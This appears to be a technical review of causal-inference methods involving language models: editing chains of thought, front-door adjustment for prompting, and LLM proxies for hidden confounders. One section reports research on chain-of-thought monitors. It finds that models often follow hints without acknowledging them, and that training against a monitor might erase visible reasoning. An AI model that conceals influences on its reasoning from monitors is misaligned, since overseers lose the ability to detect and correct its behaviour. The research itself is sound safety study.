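Gemma and Llama followed more errors on the tasks they found harder. DeepSeek's model, which learned from a system trained to reason at length, followed far fewer on the two harder tasks, despite its low accuracy on hard reasoning. Jia and Mu suggest that this training makes a model more likely to check its work.

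The three tasks also differ in the kind of error that the researchers introduced. They changed numbers in school maths but inserted false statements in the other two. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of error on both school maths and harder multi-step arithmetic:

| Error | School maths | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

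Gemma followed both kinds of error more often on the harder task. In a statistical model of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. On multi-step arithmetic, however, the two kinds of error differed by 46 points in how often Gemma followed them. A false statement is easier to ignore than a wrong number, which directly corrupts the calculation.

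The clearest evidence comes from 29 subjects within the general knowledge test, which all used the same format and the same kinds of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was high, and 53.7% in "global facts", one of its hardest subjects. Across all three tasks, Gemma also followed early errors more often than late ones, at 33.5% for errors placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% for those placed three quarters of the way through.

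Jia and Mu used a language model to label many of the responses, so they had two people check a sample of 500. The two people agreed with each other every time on whether the model had followed the error, and with the original labels 96% of the time. But the original labels overstated how often models followed errors in hard reasoning. In a random part of the sample, the rate was 44% by the original labels and 24% by human judgement, still above 15% for general knowledge and 0% for school maths. It was much harder to judge whether a model had corrected an error or ignored it. Among cases in which the model had not followed the error, changing the labelling model's instructions moved the share labelled "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

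#### Keeping only the problems a model solved

Jia and Mu had to leave out problems that the model got wrong, because a wrong answer after the edit wouldn't show that the model had followed the error. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much such filtering can change a result. They changed an intermediate value in arithmetic problems and checked whether the model reached the answer that the change implied. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved.

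Let A be 1 if the model responds correctly to the change and C be 1 if it solved the original problem. The difference is then:

rate among solved problems − rate among all problems = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The two rates are equal only if responding correctly is uncorrelated with solving the original problem. Pan and Pan found a positive difference in all four models that made mistakes, though it was statistically clear in only two. In Jia and Mu's experiment, following the edit means getting the answer wrong, so the bias could go in either direction. Their filter also removed more problems from the harder tasks, so the exact size of the difficulty effect is uncertain.

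### Editing the text or the activations

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching on the same problems. The models had to follow a chain of two to six facts, such as "The r of X is Y", about made-up words and write down each intermediate word. For every step, the researchers built a second version of the prompt that led to a different word, and so to a different, known answer.

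In the text test, they replaced the written word and let the model continue. In the patching test, they kept the original word but replaced its activations at one layer with those from the second version. They counted an edit as successful only if the model reached the exact answer that the new word implied.

Qwen3-4B reached the answer implied by the change after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches. It did so after only about 11% of patches at a random position, so the written steps clearly influenced the answer. The difference between text edits and patches was 20 percentage points with two steps and 7 with six.

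Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the model relies on its stated steps, but the patching score may instead understate it. Replacing activations at layer 8 leaves the original word in the text and in the first seven layers, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas a text edit changes every layer. The true figure could therefore be closer to the text result.

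Their findings on difficulty also seem to conflict with Jia and Mu's. Qwen3-4B's patching score stayed between 75% and 79% however long the chain was. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 68% with two steps to 30% with six, so the written steps seemed to matter less to the smaller model on harder problems.

The criteria for success differ, however. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer that comes from following the error as a success, and a model that finds the problem easy can often recover from the error. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane require one exact answer, which the model can reach only if it also gets the remaining steps right. A weak model has more chances to go wrong in a longer chain, so part of the fall may come from mistakes in later steps.

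The term "load-bearing" also has a third meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) calls reasoning load-bearing when accuracy falls sharply without it. On one task with six linked facts, three models scored 95–100% with reasoning and 35–48% without it. A model can need its reasoning in this sense and still correct an error inserted into it. It can also follow an inserted error on a question it could have answered without reasoning.

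Similarity between internal states is also inconclusive evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. Many features were shared, and removing them made the answer less likely. But the amount of overlap was only weakly related to the size of this effect, and some of the important shared features represented concepts that did not appear in the written reasoning.

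### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

A *monitor* is a person or another model that reads a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The hint experiments show that if the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, the monitor can't treat that as evidence that there was none. The monitor may still detect the influence by looking for steps that don't follow, as in the electrical path example. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that monitors could do this well when using a hint created a mismatch in the reasoning, as it did in maths.

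Monitoring is more promising when the model has to write out its reasoning to do the task. Emmons and colleagues found this with Google's Gemini models in 2025. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using difficult science questions that each model could usually answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, and complex hints required the model to calculate it.

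All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, and many did so without acknowledging it. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. With complex hints, this difference was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always acknowledged them.

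With only 60 questions per model, a 5-point difference is three questions. Dhoot and colleagues also can't tell whether the models were unable to work out a complex hint silently or were less willing to use it once they had to reason about it.

Models differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. Developers who rely on monitoring would therefore have to test each new model on the tasks that concern them.

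The models usually wrote down the steps for working out a hint, even when they could do it without writing. Because the models didn't need to write the steps, Dhoot and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor could remove this habit. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that its training method made models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning.

Jia and Mu point out that when an error in the reasoning does influence the answer, a monitor has to catch it before the model finishes, because on hard tasks the model will often carry the error through to the answer. On easy tasks, flagging the same error may be a false alarm.

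Correcting a model's written reasoning by hand does not guarantee that its answer will reflect the correction. If a doctor changes one item on a model's diagnostic checklist, the model may still base its verdict on the original notes. Where a fixed rule connects the checklist to the verdict, Somov and colleagues' results suggest letting an ordinary program apply the rule.

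## Front-door adjustment used for prompting

Some researchers use a model's written reasoning to correct its biases. A model may learn from its training text to associate certain phrases with certain answers, and may then give those answers even where the phrases are irrelevant. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, treat the source of these associations as a hidden confounder U that influences both the prompt X and the answer A. Since nobody can measure U, they use front-door adjustment, with the chain of thought R as the mediator. The two factors in the formula are then P(r | x), the probability that the model writes a given chain, and the inner sum, which is the probability of the answer given that chain, averaged over prompts.

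### Causal Prompting step by step

Nobody can list every chain or every prompt, so Zhang and colleagues approximate both factors by sampling:

1. **Sample.** The model reads the test question with a few worked examples and writes 40 chains of thought.
2. **Group.** A small language model, BERT, turns each chain into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the chains into eight groups. The chain nearest the centre represents its group, and the group's share of the 40 chains stands in for P(r | x).
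3. **Improve.** For each representative chain, a search finds training questions whose stored *wrong* reasoning resembles it. A new prompt shows one to three of these questions with both the wrong and the correct reasoning, and the model then writes ten improved versions of the chain. The share of the ten that reach an answer stands in for the inner sum.
4. **Combine.** Each answer's share is multiplied by the group's weight, and the answer with the highest total wins.

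One test question asks for the most profit a merchant can make from either $5,000 of jewellery that rises by 2.5% or $8,000 of gadgets that rise by 1.2%. The right answer is $125. Of the 40 chains, 19 answered $96 and 18 answered $125, so *majority voting*, which picks the most common answer, gets it wrong. The method could correct this. Suppose there were only two groups, of 24 and 16 chains, and the improved chains reached $125 4 times out of 10 for the larger group and 9 times out of 10 for the smaller. Weighting each group by its share of the chains gives $125 a total of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, so the method would choose it.

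Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 on seven datasets covering maths, questions that require combining facts from several documents, sentiment, inference and fact checking. Their method beat majority voting in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 2.4 to 17.3 percentage points. It also helped on texts altered to mislead a model. Llama 2's accuracy on altered sentiment texts rose from 42.6% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 75.2% to 73.0%. We would expect this pattern if the method makes a model rely less on misleading cues.

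### Adding documents

Many questions come with documents that contain the answer. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, object that such documents can influence both the question and the reasoning, which makes them a confounder of the mediator. Their solution is *conditional* front-door adjustment, in which the front-door conditions only have to hold among cases with the same documents. With q for the question, c for the chain and e for the documents, their formula is:

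P(A | do(q)) = Σ P(c | q, e) × P(A | c, q, e) × P(e), summed over c and e

Their method samples 30 chains and sorts them into five groups. It then asks the model for the five most relevant names or other entities in the documents and writes five altered versions, each with four of the five replaced. The model answers the question again for each version. The method uses the share of new chains that still resemble the original as P(c | q, e). For P(A | c, q, e), it counts how many of those similar chains now lead to a *different* answer.

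That count measures sensitivity to the documents, which is reasonable to want because an answer based on a document should change when the document does. But the count isn't the probability in the formula. If nine of ten similar chains still give the original answer, the probability of that answer is 90% and the method's score is 10%.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four datasets:

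| Model | Majority voting | Causal Prompting | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

The conditional version was also less sensitive to noise. When Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant text to the documents for a set of science questions, its score with Llama 3 fell by 0.8 points, compared with 2.9 for Causal Prompting and 4.1 for majority voting. Much of its advantage depends on which entities it replaces. Using the same formula but replacing the least relevant entities lowered Llama 3's average from 40.6 to 37.2, slightly below Causal Prompting's.

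### Shorter reasoning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, combine the two approaches. A small classifier identifies the kind of reasoning a question needs. The method uses the standard formula for arithmetic and the conditional one for questions that combine several pieces of information. For common-sense questions and fact checking, the choice depends on whether documents are available. The model writes short notes, called sketches, instead of full chains. The method needs 9 sketches and 12 final answers per question, compared with 40 chains and 80 answers for Causal Prompting.

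With GPT-3.5, the adaptive version beat Causal Prompting on a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions (84.5% against 74.0%) and on fact checking (79.5% against 77.1%), but did worse on school maths and common-sense questions. Replacing the sketches with full chains raised its score on three of the seven datasets, including fact checking, where it reached 83.2%.

The size of these gains is hard to judge because the baselines differ so much between papers. On school maths (GSM8K), the scores were:

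| Source | Model | One chain | Majority voting | Causal Prompting | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 74.1% | 82.4% | 88.0% | |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% | 79.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 71.9% | 80.2% | 85.4% | |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 41.8% | 62.0% | 84.2% | 81.5% |

The adaptive version beats majority voting by 49 points on Llama 3.1, but its score there is lower than majority voting's score on the older Llama 3 in the first row. Voting over several chains also shouldn't normally do worse than a single chain. The most likely explanation is an error in the baseline runs, such as in how the program extracted the answers.

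Another result in Li and colleagues' table can't be right as printed. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts, GPT-3.5 with the adaptive version has an exact-match score of 77.0 and an F1 score of 67.2. F1 gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for overlapping words, so it can't be lower than the exact-match score on the same answers.

### What could confound a prompt?

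The causal interpretation raises problems of its own. Except where a source is named, the objections from here on are the author's own.

In the example of models A and B, difficulty was a confounder because users chose a model with the task in mind. In a prompting experiment, the researcher chooses the prompt, and the model's biases have no influence on that choice. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, accordingly treat prompting as an intervention, whose effect is the change it makes to the probabilities of different outputs. To measure that effect, researchers can run the same prompt many times and count the answers. Nothing remains to adjust for:

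P(A | do(x)) = P(A | x)

The model's bias is real, but it is part of the prompt's effect. If a phrase in the prompt makes a biased model give the wrong answer, the phrase caused that answer, so an unbiased estimate of the prompt's effect on the model would still show the bias.

It's also unclear what U stands for. If it is a fixed property of the model's weights, it is the same for every prompt, so it can't make prompts and answers vary together. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a "latent concept" or "implicit reasoning results" that the model follows instead of its written chain. But a model forms these in response to the prompt, which would make U a second mediator that bypasses the written reasoning.

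#### Confounding in the training text

A more charitable interpretation places the confounder in the text that the model learned from. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, consider a hidden context, such as what a writer has in mind, that influences both the beginning of a text and its continuation. Suppose 20% of all puzzles on the web are trick questions, but 80% of those that begin with "Think carefully" are. The answer is "none" for 90% of trick questions and 10% of ordinary ones, whatever the opening words. A model trained on these puzzles learns that after "Think carefully" the answer is "none" with probability:

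0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

If somebody had added the words to puzzles at random, the figure would have been:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

The gap between these figures is ordinary confounding, and it could mislead a model when a user adds "Think carefully" to an ordinary puzzle. But the 26% describes the process that produced the puzzles, and the trained model still responds to the prompt with 74%. The 26% is also not always the better figure to use, because the opening words of a puzzle copied from the web are useful evidence that it is a trick question.

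In principle, front-door adjustment could recover the 26% from the model's learned probabilities, but only if the writer's context affected the reasoning in the training text solely through the opening words. This condition is unlikely to hold, because people who know that a puzzle is a trick question usually reason about it differently.

### Can the reasoning serve as the mediator?

The front-door formula also requires the chain of thought to carry the whole effect of the prompt, but the experiments that edited written reasoning found that answers often don't depend on it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) likewise concludes that models probably mix real reasoning with explanations made up afterwards. Zhang and colleagues justify introducing U by citing evidence that a model's answer may not follow from its chain, but this evidence also counts against treating the chain as a complete mediator.

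Hidden influences on the chain are a further problem, and the researchers acknowledge leaving some out. To make their graph fit the front-door conditions, Zhang and colleagues "ignore the confounder of R with other variables". They concede in an appendix that U may influence the reasoning and that other hidden variables may confound each step, but say such graphs are very difficult to deal with. Li and colleagues also assume a single confounder, partly because this "facilitates tractable causal analysis". The conditional version allows for documents that influence the reasoning, but only because researchers can see the documents.

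Both papers defend the assumption by observing that models often reason correctly until the last step, where bias causes an error. This fits the merchant example, in which a wrong chain calculates both profits correctly and then picks the option with the higher total value. It doesn't fit the main example in Zhao and colleagues' paper, which asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared in the musical *Hairspray* with a list of other performers. The correct actress is Kerry Marie Butler, but in its second step one chain picks Marissa Jaret Winokur, who is one of the listed performers. The remaining steps extract Winokur's middle name correctly.

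The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a bias could easily affect both. For one fixed model this isn't confounding, because the weights don't vary and the model's next word depends only on the text so far. If U is meant to vary, for example between models with different training, it would influence both the reasoning and the answer, and the front-door conditions would fail. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) draws the model's bias as an influence on every variable in its graph. Instead of using front-door adjustment, it inserts errors into reasoning chains and checks whether the model prefers the original continuation to the damaged one.

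### The average that drops out

Front-door adjustment depends on averaging over *other* values of the cause, as when the estimate for model A also used B's tasks. Zhao and colleagues remove this average from their formula because the question "can be treated as a constant rather than a random variable". Li and colleagues do the same. But without the average, the standard formula is just a long way of writing the unadjusted probability:

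Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(A | r, x) = P(A | x)

In the earlier example, this gives 0.75 × 71% + 0.25 × 51% = 66%, which is A's raw success rate. The adjusted rate was 75%.

The conditional formula reduces in the same way to Σₑ P(A | q, e) × P(e). This is back-door adjustment for the documents, and it does not adjust for U. Li and colleagues also keep the documents fixed, which leaves only P(A | q, e), and majority voting already estimates that.

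Causal Prompting keeps the average in its formula, but its third step doesn't calculate it. The test question stays the same throughout, and the search picks the examples most useful for correcting the chain instead of the representative sample of prompts that the formula requires. The model also rewrites the chain, which must stay fixed under the formula. A literal average over questions wouldn't work either. A chain about jewellery and gadgets occurs with only one question, so there is no overlap, and the model's answer to a different question after reading that chain wouldn't help the merchant.

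### What higher accuracy can show

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, whereas an identified effect would be the model's actual response to a prompt. A method can improve accuracy while making the estimate of the effect worse. In the merchant example, the probability of "$96" estimated from the sampled chains is about 48%. A method that lowers this figure gives a better answer but a less accurate estimate of what the prompt does to the model.

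The gains could instead come from drawing more samples or from showing the model corrected mistakes. In the main comparison, majority voting used 40 chains of thought, while Causal Prompting used 40 chains and up to 80 further answers. Zhang and colleagues also skipped the second stage when enough of the first 40 answers agreed, and they report results for the agreement threshold that worked best for each dataset and model. Applying the second stage to every question made results markedly worse on sentiment analysis, inference and fact checking, because examples pairing wrong and correct reasoning led the model to reverse some right answers.

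They did run a comparison at equal computing cost, with up to 100 votes for the baseline. Majority voting levelled off and their method stayed ahead, so extra samples alone don't explain the gains. Their tests of individual components, on Llama 3, help to show what does:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over 40 chains | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
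| Causal Prompting | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| Without weights for the groups | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |
| Eight random chains with equal weights | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| Random worked examples | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |

Zhang and colleagues take the large drop in the third row as evidence that the front-door weights matter, but the weights solve a problem that clustering creates. A group with one odd chain gets ten answers, the same number as a group with 15 similar chains, so counting all the answers equally gives the odd chain far too much influence. Eight chains picked at random don't have this problem, and with equal weights they score higher on all four datasets. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue they keep most of the gain over majority voting, which suggests that much of the benefit there comes from letting the model revise its reasoning using corrected examples.

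Researchers could separate the effect of adjustment from that of averaging by using the design in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), which counts every token a method generates and compares the method with majority voting that uses the same number of tokens. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of the seven methods tested, including self-criticism and debate between copies of a model, was reliably better than voting. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) reported similar results on larger models. Neither study covers front-door prompting.

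One of Mirzaei's tests also keeps the samples the same. The model writes eight answers, and then either the model picks the best one or a program picks the most common one. Picking the most common answer scored 8 to 11 points higher on the smallest model and 1 to 2 points higher on the largest, where the difference could be due to chance. Only the last step differed, so it must explain any real difference in scores.

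A similar test of Causal Prompting would give majority voting the same pairs of wrong and correct examples and the same number of tokens. It would also apply the different weighting rules to the same set of final answers. If the front-door weights still did better, they would be a useful way to combine answers, but that would not make them an estimate of a causal effect. Researchers can measure that effect directly by running the prompt again.

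## Estimating hidden confounders from text

Researchers also use language models to recover confounders that a database leaves out. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) gives a medical example. When a blood clot causes a stroke, doctors can give a drug that breaks up the clot or one that thins the blood. They usually have to act within three hours, which makes a randomised trial difficult, so an analyst might use hospital records instead. The outcome is the level of a blood protein that indicates how much of the clot has dissolved.

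The database contains each patient's age, sex and blood pressure, but not whether they had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that may influence both the choice of drug and recovery. Doctors and nurses may have mentioned signs of it in their notes. A language model can use those notes to produce an imperfect proxy for the condition.

### When experts have labelled some of the notes

If experts have labelled a sample of the notes, the analyst can measure the model's error rate and apply the matrix correction described earlier. Lee and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification*, did this with MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. They studied whether a heart ultrasound lowers the risk that a patient with sepsis dies within 28 days. Smoking may affect both the risk and the decision to scan, but the database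 has no field for it. They trained a small medical language model on 398 notes that lung specialists had labelled, and it classified 86% of another 101 notes correctly.

The model identified only 4 of the 11 current smokers in those 101 test notes, with no false positives. It classified 93 of the 4,735 sepsis patients as current smokers. Because there were no false positives in the test, the correction simply multiplies 93 by 11/4, giving about 256. If the model had identified one more smoker in the test notes, the corrected number would be 205, and with one fewer it would be 341.

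The corrected odds ratio for death was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.98. Earlier analyses that ignored smoking gave values from 0.64 to 0.84. Lee and Wood-Doughty say this comparison can neither prove nor refute confounding by smoking. Most of the uncertainty they measured came from the error rate. Resampling only the patients gave an interval from 0.87 to 0.90, while resampling only the 101 test notes gave 0.77 to 0.98.

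There are other reasons to treat the 0.89 with caution:

- The model gave no answer for 64 patients, whom the main analysis left out. Counting them as "unknown" changed the odds ratio to 0.82, which is within the earlier range.
- The risk ratio printed beside it is 0.88. Both figures can't be right, because when a treatment lowers a risk, the odds ratio is always further below 1 than the risk ratio.
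- One of the four smoking categories is "unknown", which describes the note and not the patient. Adjusting for it can't remove confounding by whether those patients smoked.
- The test notes came from a different dataset. Experts had labelled 62% of them "unknown", but the model gave that label to only 25% of the sepsis patients, so its error rate may have differed too.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) tries to do without expert labels by combining several imperfect AI measurements of the same hidden category.

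### Four ways to get the proxies wrong

Chen and colleagues consider cases in which cost, privacy law or a missed diagnosis prevents anyone from labeling notes. Without labels, the analyst can't measure the error rate, so Chen and colleagues use proximal causal inference, which requires two proxies for the hidden confounder. Suitable proxies are hard to find among a database's ordinary columns. Shortness of breath, for example, may be unsuitable because it may influence which drug a doctor chooses, and the lack of oxygen may affect how the clot heals. They therefore construct both proxies from text, and they describe four pitfalls.

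If an analyst adjusts for a model's answer as if it were the diagnosis itself, some confounding remains unless the model is always right. Some confounding also remained when a label with 80% accuracy was used in place of task difficulty.

Notes written after the treatment cause the same problem as a task labeller that reads the whole transcript. A discharge summary, for example, may report that the clot dissolved. Analysts can use time stamps to keep only notes written before the treatment.

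Two proxies taken from the same note have related errors, because one ambiguous phrase can distort both. Running the same model on the same note twice produces identical proxies, so the method reduces to adjusting for a single prediction. Chen and colleagues instead use notes by different people, such as a nurse's note and the report on a heart scan. The two notes may be correlated, but only through the hidden condition and the measured covariates.

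One model can in theory read both notes, but the same bias may then affect both answers about a patient. For example, the model may answer "yes" whenever a note lists many medicines. Chen and colleagues got better results with two different models.

The finished design has five steps:

1. Keep only notes written before the treatment.
2. Choose two kinds of note, written by different people.
3. Have one model answer yes or no from the first note and another model answer from the second. The answers are the proxies Z and W.
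4. Check how strongly Z and W are related, and stop if the relationship is too weak or too strong.
5. Predict W from Z, the treatment and the measured covariates. Then run a regression of the outcome on the treatment, the predicted W and the covariates. The coefficient on the treatment is the estimated effect.

The last step is a linear version of the bridge function. Replacing W with its prediction averages out the second model's reading errors, which would otherwise bias the estimate.

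Chen and colleagues also assume that the hidden confounder is a yes-or-no condition and that the notes only record events, without influencing the treatment. The second assumption is hard to meet, since doctors often order a heart scan to help them choose a treatment. The design still works if one of the two notes influences the treatment, but not if both do.

The method in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) learns a short summary of all the proxies and covariates that makes the treatment groups comparable, and then adjusts for that summary. Researchers therefore don't have to decide which proxy is Z and which is W.

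### How well the design worked

Chen and colleagues first tested the design on fully simulated data with a true effect of 1.3. From the formulas they used, an analyst who ignored the hidden confounder would get about 1.46. The last column of the table gives the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the two proxies, which the next part explains:

| Proxies | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Odds ratio between proxies |
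|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two texts | 1.304 | 1.209 to 1.394 | 1.35 to 1.42 |
| Two models, two texts | 1.343 | 1.273 to 1.425 | 1.82 to 1.94 |
| Two models, one text | 1.407 | 1.376 to 1.479 | 7.9 to 8.4 |
| One model, one text | 1.430 | 1.405 to 1.495 | About 10¹⁶ |

Using one model on one text removed less than a fifth of the bias. The "texts" were four numbers, and one of the two "models" was trained on the true values of the confounder, so the experiment tests the logic of the design, not a language model's ability to read.

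The second test used *semi-synthetic data*, real records to which researchers add a simulated treatment or outcome so that they know the true effect. Chen and colleagues took notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, hid one diagnosis at a time, and simulated both the treatment and the outcome, again with a true effect of 1.3. They then used two open models, Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, to infer from the notes whether each patient was likely to have the hidden diagnosis.

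They tried eight combinations of diagnosis and note types, each with one model and with two, for a total of 16 settings. Only two passed the check in step 4, and both used two models. In one, the hidden diagnosis was heart failure, and the models read heart-scan reports and nursing notes. In the other, it was coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), and the models read heart-scan and radiology reports. Both estimates had little bias, and both confidence intervals contained the true effect. Adjusting directly for Flan's answer gave a large bias for every diagnosis. No setting with atrial fibrillation, the condition in the original example, passed the check.

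Even the proxies that passed were weak. OLMo was right about heart failure for 59% of patients, whereas always answering "no" would have been right for 65%. Proximal inference can still use such a proxy, because the odds of a "yes" were 1.4 times as high for patients who had the condition.

### What the odds-ratio check can detect

For the check in step 4, the analyst computes the odds ratio between the two models' outputs among patients with the same measured covariates. This is the odds that one model outputs "yes" when the other does, divided by the odds that it outputs "yes" when the other outputs "no". A ratio of 1 means the outputs are unrelated, so at least one model's outputs probably contain no information about the condition. A very high ratio suggests that the outputs are also related through something besides the condition. Chen and colleagues continue only if the whole confidence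 interval lies between 1 and an upper limit, which they set at 2.

The check caught the mistake of using the same text twice. It also rejected the proxies for hypertension, which were right only 49% and 52% of the time, and one pair of notes for atherosclerosis, whose interval was 2.05 to 2.66. Chen and colleagues read some of those notes and found a patient with lung cancer, which influenced both notes and was not among the covariates.

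Because the data were semi-synthetic, they could also calculate the odds ratio among patients with the same true diagnosis, which should be 1. It was 1.09 and 1.16 in the two settings that passed. An analyst with real data can't calculate this odds ratio, so the choice of upper limit matters. In the atherosclerosis setting that passed, the interval ended at 1.995, so a limit of 1.9 would have rejected a good estimate.

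A fixed limit can also reject proxies for being accurate. Suppose half of all patients have the condition, and two models are each right 70% of the time with unrelated errors. Both say "yes" for 29% of patients, both say "no" for 29%, and they disagree in each direction for 21%:

odds ratio = (0.29 × 0.29) / (0.21 × 0.21) = 1.9

If both models were right 80% of the time, the ratio would be 4.5, and these better proxies would fail the check even though nothing is wrong with them. Two models that detected lung cancer instead of the heart condition, with 70% accuracy and at the same prevalence, would also have a ratio of 1.9. They would pass the check even though their predictions give no information about the confounder.

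In the atrial fibrillation results, for example, Flan's answers from the heart-scan reports and from the reports on electrical recordings of the heart agreed often enough for a ratio of about 14. If the two kinds of report shared nothing but the condition, Flan's published accuracy would imply a ratio of about 3.8 (ignoring the covariates), so the check correctly rejected the answers. But a limit of 2 would have rejected them even at 3.8. To set a better limit, an analyst needs to know roughly how accurate the models are, which is hard to find out without labels.

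### Confounders that a model fills in

Some analysts have a table of data and no notes. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using a language model's general knowledge instead. Its method, ProCI, works in rounds:

1. The model reads descriptions of the recorded variables and proposes a missing confounder. For a job training programme, DeepSeek-R1 proposed access to childcare, criminal record and employment history.
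2. The model chooses a type of distribution for the new variable. For each person, it estimates the distribution's parameters from that person's covariates, treatment and outcome, and a program draws a value.
3. The model guesses the outcome that each person would have had under the other treatment.
4. A statistical test checks whether the treatment is independent of the two outcomes, given the covariates and the new variable. If it isn't, the model proposes another confounder.

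The proposed confounders may be useful, because an analyst who sees "criminal record" on the list can try to obtain that information. The values ProCI fills in are more doubtful, since nobody has checked whether any of these people has a criminal record. If two people have identical data, ProCI is equally likely to assign a criminal record to each, even if only one of them has one.

The values therefore contain no new information about any individual. Without difficulty labels, the log of models A and B is consistent with either model being better. A procedure that uses only the log and its own random draws must give the same answer in both cases, apart from chance, so it is wrong in at least one.

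The model can add general knowledge, for example that a criminal record makes people less likely both to join the programme and to find a job. If its estimates of how strong these links are were exactly right for the people in the study, its draws could give the right average effect. But the analyst can't confirm this from the data, and so has replaced the assumption of no hidden confounder with the assumption that the model has described the confounder correctly.

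If the model's description is wrong, the draws can create bias where there was none. Suppose that in a randomised trial, 60 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated patients recover, an effect of 20 percentage points. A model then labels 80% of those who recovered and 20% of those who didn't as high-income. Among patients labelled high-income, 48 of 56 treated and 32 of 44 untreated patients recovered, a difference of 13 points, and the difference is the same among the others. Adjusting for the invented income therefore reduces a correct estimate by about a third. In the paper's own example, a model infers patients' income partly from whether they had surgery and recovered.

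The independence test offers little protection, because the model supplies half of the outcomes being tested. Suppose a model fills in the missing outcomes in the log of A and B using the raw success rates. It gives B a 74% success rate on the tasks that went to A, and A a 66% success rate on the tasks that went to B. Both sets of tasks now have the same pair of success rates, so the test passes, but B still falsely appears to be 8 percentage points better. The paper proves that, in large samples, the test gives the same result on imputed values as on real ones, but the proof assumes that the imputed values closely match the real ones in the way the test requires.

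The paper tested ProCI on two standard datasets, one about twins' survival and one about job training. It added confounders imputed by GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 to five methods of estimating effects, and it reports consistent improvement. In its main results, the error fell in 59 of 80 comparisons, rose in 20 and stayed the same in one. On new job training data, GPT-4o's confounders reduced the error of one method, CFR-Wass, from 0.149 to 0.040, but raised the error of another, TARNet, from 0.147 to 0.322. DeepSeek-R1's confounders lowered TARNet's error to 0.066.

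As evidence that the imputed confounders add information, the paper shows that they are more closely related to the treatment and the outcome than random variables are. But this would be true of almost any variable that depends on the treatment and the outcome.

A model's predictions are much safer to use in a randomised trial. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses predictions of patients' outcomes to adjust for chance differences between the groups. Because randomisation has already removed the confounding, poor predictions don't bias the estimate under the paper's method, though they may not make it more precise.

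### What a numerical representation leaves out

Analysts can also adjust for the text as a whole without naming a confounder. A language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and the analyst adjusts for those numbers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) cites a proof from 2020 that a suitably trained embedding can be enough for back-door adjustment. It also cites a warning that using the same data to discover text features and estimate effects may produce spurious effects, unless analysts split the sample or commit to an analysis beforehand.

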